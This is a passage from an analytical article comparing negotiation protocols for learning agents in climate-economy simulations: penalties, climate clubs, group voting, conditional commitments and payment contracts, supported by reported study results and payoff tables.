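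The floor should also apply to the agent's payoff over the whole period that matters to its owner. In the energy example, a floor on each day's payoff would stop either consumer from moving, because the one that moves pays $550 that day instead of $500. A floor on the average payoff over two days would let them take turns and each save an average of $100 a day.

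## Changing the protocol

RICE-N's standard protocol binds a region to the highest mitigation rate it has accepted or successfully offered, usually about 0.9, and a single rejection rarely lowers that rate. Researchers have tried several other protocols in RICE-N and in simpler games. Most of the RICE-N studies report temperature and output but not what each region earned, so they don't show whether the new protocol removed the economic loss.

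### Replacing the mask with a penalty

An action mask makes an agreement impossible to break, while a penalty lets an agent break it by giving up a known amount of payoff, which limits the loss from a bad deal. Suppose agent 1 has accepted deal B by mistake, so it gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get without a deal. If the penalty for returning to no deal is 0.5, it can leave and get 3.5. If the penalty is 2, leaving would give it only 2, so it keeps the deal and gets 3, as it would under a mask.

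The penalty must also be large enough to make agents keep worthwhile deals. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues tested this in a simulation of four identical countries over 70 years. Each year, a country sets its effort on clean energy, methane and land use at 0, 0.5 or 1, and can also invest in protection against climate damage. The countries negotiate only over methane. A country that does less than its highest commitment receives the same penalty however far it falls short.

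A country gains little by cheating. In the earlier example, which assumed medium climate damage, a country that reduces its effort while the others keep theirs gains 0.09, and the other three together lose three times as much.

The researchers trained the countries three times at each penalty level. The table gives the range of scores over the three runs, excluding the penalties.

| Penalty | Four countries together | Single countries | Peak warming (degrees) |
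|---|---|---|---|
| None (non-binding) | −89.50 to −88.15 | −23.00 to −21.94 | 1.54 to 1.56 |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | −21.56 to −21.18 | 1.47 to 1.48 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | −21.92 to −21.11 | 1.47 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | −23.72 to −21.28 | 1.47 to 1.48 |
| Fixed equal effort | −87.12 | −21.78 | 1.51 |

In this study, binding agreements with a low or medium penalty raised every country's payoff. With either penalty, every country in every run did better than any country did under non-binding agreements, though the smallest gap with a medium penalty was only 0.02. The study has no runs without negotiation, but non-binding agreements are a reasonable substitute because countries can ignore them without penalty.

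Countries broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments and were penalized 0.05 to 0.15 in total, implying that the low penalty was only about 0.01 per breach. But the defector's gain of 0.09 is spread over 70 years, or about 0.001 a year, so even this penalty probably outweighed most of the temptation to defect. The comparison is rough because the defector in the benchmark may have cut back on more than methane.

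### When the penalty is too high

No country broke a commitment under the medium or high penalty. But under the high penalty, countries stopped making ambitious commitments. The average level they accepted was at most 0.32, compared with up to 0.83 under the medium penalty, and their combined score fell.

Random exploration may be part of the reason. A country that still picks its methane effort at random has a one-third chance of falling short of a commitment of 0.5 and a two-thirds chance of falling short of a commitment of 1. A high penalty therefore makes ambitious commitments less rewarding before a country has learned to keep them. Training could start with a low penalty and raise it later, but Moll-Elsborg and colleagues did not test this.

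The evidence for the decline is fairly weak. The best run with the high penalty scored −85.71, close to the worst run with the medium penalty at −85.57, so one or two poor runs may explain most of the difference. Peak warming hardly changed, which suggests countries lost more to the cost of climate policy than to extra damage. Still, one country scored −23.72, lower than any country under non-binding agreements, so a severe penalty can leave a single party worse off.

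These results don't show that a penalty would remove the loss in RICE-N. In the four-country simulation, climate damage grows with the fourth power of warming, and joint mitigation benefits every country. In RICE-N, heavy mitigation seems to cost the regions more than it returns within the century. Each country also takes part in far fewer proposals than a region in RICE-N, so it is less likely to take on a high commitment by accident. The researchers tested penalties only under medium damage. The defector gained 0.09 under medium damage and 0.29 under high damage, so a penalty that works in one setting may be too low in another.

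### Climate clubs

A climate club is a group of countries that agree on a level of mitigation and charge tariffs on goods from countries that do less. The economist William Nordhaus proposed the idea to make free-riding expensive. Renting and colleagues built a version called Basic Club for RICE-N.

Every five years, regions propose mitigation levels and accept or reject one another's proposals. Each region must honor the highest level it has accepted, and regions at the same level form a club. A club must charge a region at a lower level a tariff of at least 10 minus that region's level, so a club at level 9 charges a region at level 7 a tariff of at least 3. For regions at the club's level or higher, the same formula sets the maximum tariff, so a club at level 6 charges a region at level 8 at most 2.

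Warming was 2.09 degrees under Basic Club and 4.43 degrees with no protocol. The tariffs probably can't explain this difference, because in this version of RICE-N they hurt only the region that charges them. The rules may even require club members to harm themselves. Renting and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say it must be corrected before anyone tests whether clubs survive when members leave.

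Basic Club also keeps the highest-rate rule. Under random bargaining, a region with 26 proposals to answer still has a 74% chance of ending up at the top level. That is enough to cause a lot of mitigation that no region chose.

In a variant called Discrete Defection, a region can declare at each step that it won't honor its commitment. Warming then rose to 3.20 degrees. Since tariffs don't hurt, a selfish region that had learned to use this option should defect nearly every time, and warming should be close to 4.43 degrees. Instead, it was close to 3.26, the midpoint between the results with Basic Club and with no protocol. Regions that defected at random half the time would produce roughly this result, if warming rises in proportion to emissions. The option to defect may therefore have reduced mitigation without the regions learning when to use it.

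The researchers also tried free trade for club members, permanent maximum tariffs on any region that defects once, and a rule that sets a defector's mitigation to zero. Discrete Defection gave the best balance of gross output and temperature, but they recommend plain Basic Club because they think the simulation understates climate damage. Discrete Defection is more useful for investigating the economic loss because it lets regions escape bad commitments. However, the comparison doesn't include the regions' rewards, which would show whether they gained from escaping.

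Zhang and colleagues tested two protocols, the standard one and Basic Club. They report a minor drop in production for both, but as explained earlier, this doesn't show how much the regions' payoffs fell.

### Bargaining in groups

*Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation* reduces the number of proposals by dividing the 27 regions into nine groups of three. Each group contains a region with plenty of capital and one with a large population. The groups send one another proposals for an average mitigation rate and an average savings rate. A group accepts a proposal if at least two of its members vote for it, and the members divide the group's commitment among themselves. A region that often disagrees with its partners can swap places with a similar region from another group. In a related approach, *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023) has regions negotiate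 through existing trade groups.

The 26% chance of a 0.9 floor doesn't apply here because it was calculated for bargaining within groups, and these groups bargain with one another. If promises and requests both count, as in the standard protocol, each group is party to 16 proposals, and random bargaining gives it a 56% chance of having to average the top rate.

Voting makes accidental commitments rarer, but only once regions have started to refuse. If each member accepts a proposal with probability p, the group accepts it with probability

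3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 50%, the group also accepts half of all proposals, but at p = 10% it accepts only 2.8%. A region that becomes more selective should therefore benefit more clearly than it would when bargaining alone.

The disadvantage is that a region can no longer protect itself by refusing everything, because its two partners can outvote it. The rules can then impose a loss even on a fully trained selfish region, depending on how its group divides the work.

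The paper compares five settings:

| Protocol | Warming (degrees) | Gross output |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.47 | 6,608 |
| Standard protocol | 1.93 | 4,333 |
| Fixed groups, mitigation only | 3.89 | 5,922 |
| Fixed groups, mitigation and savings | 3.41 | 7,569 |
| Changing groups, mitigation and savings | 3.79 | 7,630 |

Fixed groups that negotiated only over mitigation produced less than regions that did not negotiate. Output rose above the no-negotiation level only when the protocol also bound regions to minimum savings rates. The researchers present this higher output as an economic gain, but regions that save more consume a smaller share of what they produce.

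Suppose regions save 10% of their output of 6,608 without negotiation. Ignoring trade, they consume the other 90%, or about 5,947. Under the protocol with the highest output, 7,630, they would consume less than 5,947 if they saved more than 22%. The paper doesn't report consumption or reward, so the regions may have been poorer under that protocol.

Output figures are also hard to compare across studies. The standard protocol reduced output by a third in this table, but Zhang and colleagues describe the drop as minor. A mid-competition change in the evaluation method cut the standard protocol's figure from 11,712 to 4,333.

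### Conditional commitments

Under most of these protocols, a region that refuses a deal still benefits when others cut their emissions. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose making each region's commitment depend on what the others do. A region might offer to mitigate at least 20% if the global average reaches 30%, and at least 40% if the average reaches 40%. The mechanism then binds the regions to the largest set of actions that satisfies everyone's conditions.

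In one of their examples, country A offers to match every two gigatons of global cuts with one of its own, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if global cuts reach at least 30. Together they offer 34, which meets all the conditions, so all four offers become binding. If D withdrew, only 26 would remain, so B and C would no longer have to act and A would have nothing to match. D therefore can't refuse and still benefit from the others' cuts.

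In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can gain by changing its offers together. Heitzig proved that, under certain assumptions about the agents' preferences, every strong equilibrium of the mechanism gives each agent at least its walk-away payoff, and no other outcome would make one agent better off without hurting another. This rules out a loss for fully rational agents, but learning agents may not reach such an equilibrium.

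Heitzig and colleagues tested learning in a game with two identical regions. Each produces 1 unit, pays 0.3μ² to mitigate at rate μ, and suffers climate damage that depends on both regions' emissions. If both choose the same rate, their combined payoff is

1.28 + 0.72μ − 0.6μ²

| Common mitigation rate | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (no agreement) | 1.442 |
| 0.6 (best outcome) | 1.496 |
| 0.9 | 1.442 |
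| 1.0 | 1.400 |

In this game, a moderate agreement benefits both regions, but any common rate above 0.9 leaves them worse off than no agreement. A protocol that pushes agents towards the maximum rate can therefore cause a loss.

Both regions can reach the best outcome by offering 0.6 on condition that the average is 0.6. The trained agents earned only about 1.47 together, roughly half of the possible gain. The formula gives that total for a common rate of either 0.39 or 0.81, so the total doesn't show whether they mitigated too little or too much. The researchers saw agents mitigate more than was optimal in some runs.

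Agents find it hard to undo such a commitment. If an agent withdraws a high offer, the agreement may collapse to zero. To avoid this, it first has to add a lower offer, but that has no effect while the higher one still applies, so the agent gets no reward for adding it. Regions have a very similar problem under RICE-N's standard protocol.

The researchers therefore let agents rank their offers, so the mechanism could select a lower one. This helped somewhat when there were few agents. With many agents, a single agent's poor ranking could push commitments too high again, so the researchers replaced the last step with a vote based on all the rankings. They also tried rewarding agents for the group's payoff early in training and gradually returning to selfish rewards, but this did not help significantly.

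Their results in RICE-N itself were mixed and inconclusive. They suspect the competition's learning algorithm was the cause, because it failed even in the two-region game.

### Paying an agent to accept

In the running example, agent 1 should refuse deal B, which gives the agents 3 and 9, because each agent gets 4 without a deal. Agent 2 can solve this by paying agent 1 an amount t, which changes the payoffs to 3 + t and 9 − t. Agent 1 does at least as well as without a deal if t is at least 1, and agent 2 does if t is at most 5.

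Any payment between 1 and 5 is therefore individually rational. The Nash bargaining solution picks the payment that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over no deal:

(t − 1) × (5 − t)

The product is largest at t = 3, which gives each agent 6. Agent 1 gets the same payoff as under deal A, and agent 2 gets 6 instead of 4.

Payments between regions can only redistribute the gains from an agreement. In the RICE-N experiment by Marjou and colleagues, no region gained from negotiation, so there were no winners to compensate the losers. If regions could pay one another, they would have a selfish reason to sign a costly agreement only if it produced enough benefit to cover the payments. In RICE-N, that might lead them to agree on very little mitigation, which could remove the economic loss, but warming would rise again.

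Regions in RICE-N cannot transfer wealth to each other, though Renting and colleagues recommend using tariff revenue to support poorer countries. The simulation currently discards this revenue, so paying it out would at least recover some of the consumption lost to tariffs.

### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) added contracts to games between learning agents. A contract sets out in advance how reward will move between the agents depending on what they do. One agent proposes it, and it takes effect only if every other agent accepts. The agents can still choose any action afterwards.

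They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. An agent that defects alone gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays its partner 1.5:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Agent defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. Both agents should accept the contract, because rejecting it would lead to mutual defection and a payoff of −2 each.

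The researchers then trained groups of two, four and eight agents, five times each. In their larger Prisoner's Dilemma, each of n agents gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Agents with contracts reached the best total for every group size (64 for eight agents). Agents that trained separately without contracts ended up defecting, for a total of 8 in the eight-agent group. Agents that could voluntarily give each other reward, but could not commit to doing so, did no better.

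Another of their games resembles deal B. An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and loses 100 for every step it is delayed, while each car loses 1. The total is highest when the cars let the ambulance pass, but this makes them worse off, so they have no selfish reason to agree. With a contract, the ambulance pays the cars for staying behind it. Contracts raised the total well above what separately trained agents achieved.

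Ordinary training with contracts failed in some harder games, including Cleanup with four and eight agents. The agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers instead trained the agents in two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, the agents played under randomly chosen contracts. The researchers then froze this behavior and taught the agents which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, two-stage training nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximize the agents' total payoff.

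The same approach might help in RICE-N. Regions could first learn to run their economies under randomly chosen mitigation floors, including low ones that they rarely experience now. They would then learn what a low floor is worth before learning how to get one.

Contracts that transfer reward are also easier to write than contracts that dictate actions. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* explains that an agent using action contracts may have to specify what everyone should do in every possible situation. But in *Get It in Writing*, the designers chose by hand what each contract could reward, such as a payment for each piece of garbage removed from the river.

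### Contracts between language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contracts on six language models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model to maximize its own points. Each player proposed a contract, a vote selected one, and it took effect only if all players accepted it. The table gives each model's average payoff against all the others, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

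| Model | No contracts | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.80 |

All six models earned more with contracts, which is stronger evidence for contracts than a higher total alone. But the gains were uneven. Both versions of Gemini earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, so part of their payoff came at the expense of others. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The payoffs are averages over four games, so contracts may still have lowered a model's payoff in one of them.

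Contracts worked better than the alternatives. The average was 0.70 when models could delegate their decision to a mediator with a published plan, and 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly.

Even with contracts, agents can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If everyone else rejects every contract and defects, no agent can improve its payoff by accepting and cooperating alone. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is why many newer designs require every party to accept a contract before it takes effect.

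An outsider can also fund the payments. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the smallest payments that make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector gets 5 instead of the 4 from mutual cooperation, paying each agent an extra 1 when both cooperate removes the gain from defecting alone. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium unless the outsider also offers enough to an agent that cooperates alone.

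### Who keeps the gain

If every party can veto a contract, a rational agent should not end up with less than its walk-away payoff, but it may not end up with more either. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if a single agent proposes and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium reaches the highest possible total payoff. They also show that the proposer keeps the entire gain, because it needs to give the others only what they would get by rejecting.

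For deal B, the gain over no deal is 12 − 8 = 4. If agent 2 proposes, it pays 1 and the payoffs are (4, 8). If agent 1 proposes, it asks for 5 and the payoffs are (8, 4). As with agent 2 in deal A, the other agent gets 4 whether it accepts or refuses, so the proposer may need to offer slightly more.

Letting several agents propose doesn't reliably fix this. The researchers show that the agents may then miss the highest total payoff, because one of them can behave badly at first to strengthen its position before another makes an offer. Designers can limit the size of payments to keep the split fairer, but this may rule out some good deals.

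Parties that bargain as a group can also take most of the gain. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026) studies principals who pay an agent for work. As the number of cooperating principals grows, they can capture nearly all of the value and leave the agent almost nothing beyond its costs.

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that selfish users often benefit from letting their agents pay one another. In one game it analyzes, the total payoff in the worst equilibrium without payments can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible total. With payments, even the worst equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible total when the players are in identical positions, but this guarantee doesn't hold when their positions differ.

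### Matching the change to the cause

The choice of protocol depends on why agents lose. If they accept harmful commitments by accident, an exit or a stricter acceptance rule might help, but payments won't help much. If they refuse a valuable deal because one party would lose, a payment could help, but an exit won't.

Results can also depend on how the agents learn. Raedler and Doshi-Velez (2026) compared several methods for negotiations in which parties make one binding commitment after another, including games based on a climate negotiation exercise. No method was best in all of these negotiations. A researcher should therefore test a new protocol with more than one learning algorithm before attributing a loss to the protocol.

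| Change | Cause it can remove | Side effect | Evidence on payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty instead of a mask | Agents can't escape a bad commitment | Agents break deals if it is too low and avoid ambitious ones if it is too high | Every country gained with a low or medium penalty, in three runs each |
| Climate clubs with tariffs | Free-riders pay no price | In RICE-N, tariffs can cost the members that charge them | Temperature and output only |
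| A free exit from commitments | Agents can't escape a bad commitment | Agents can also abandon deals that help the group | Temperature and output only |
| Groups that vote | Too many proposals bind each agent | A majority can impose a loss on one member | Temperature and output only |
| Conditional commitments | Agents that refuse still benefit from the others' efforts | Agents can commit to too much and struggle to reduce it | About half of the possible gain in a two-region game |
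| Contracts with payments | A deal raises the total but hurts one party | The proposer may keep all of the gain | Higher totals for learning agents, and higher average payoffs for all six language models |
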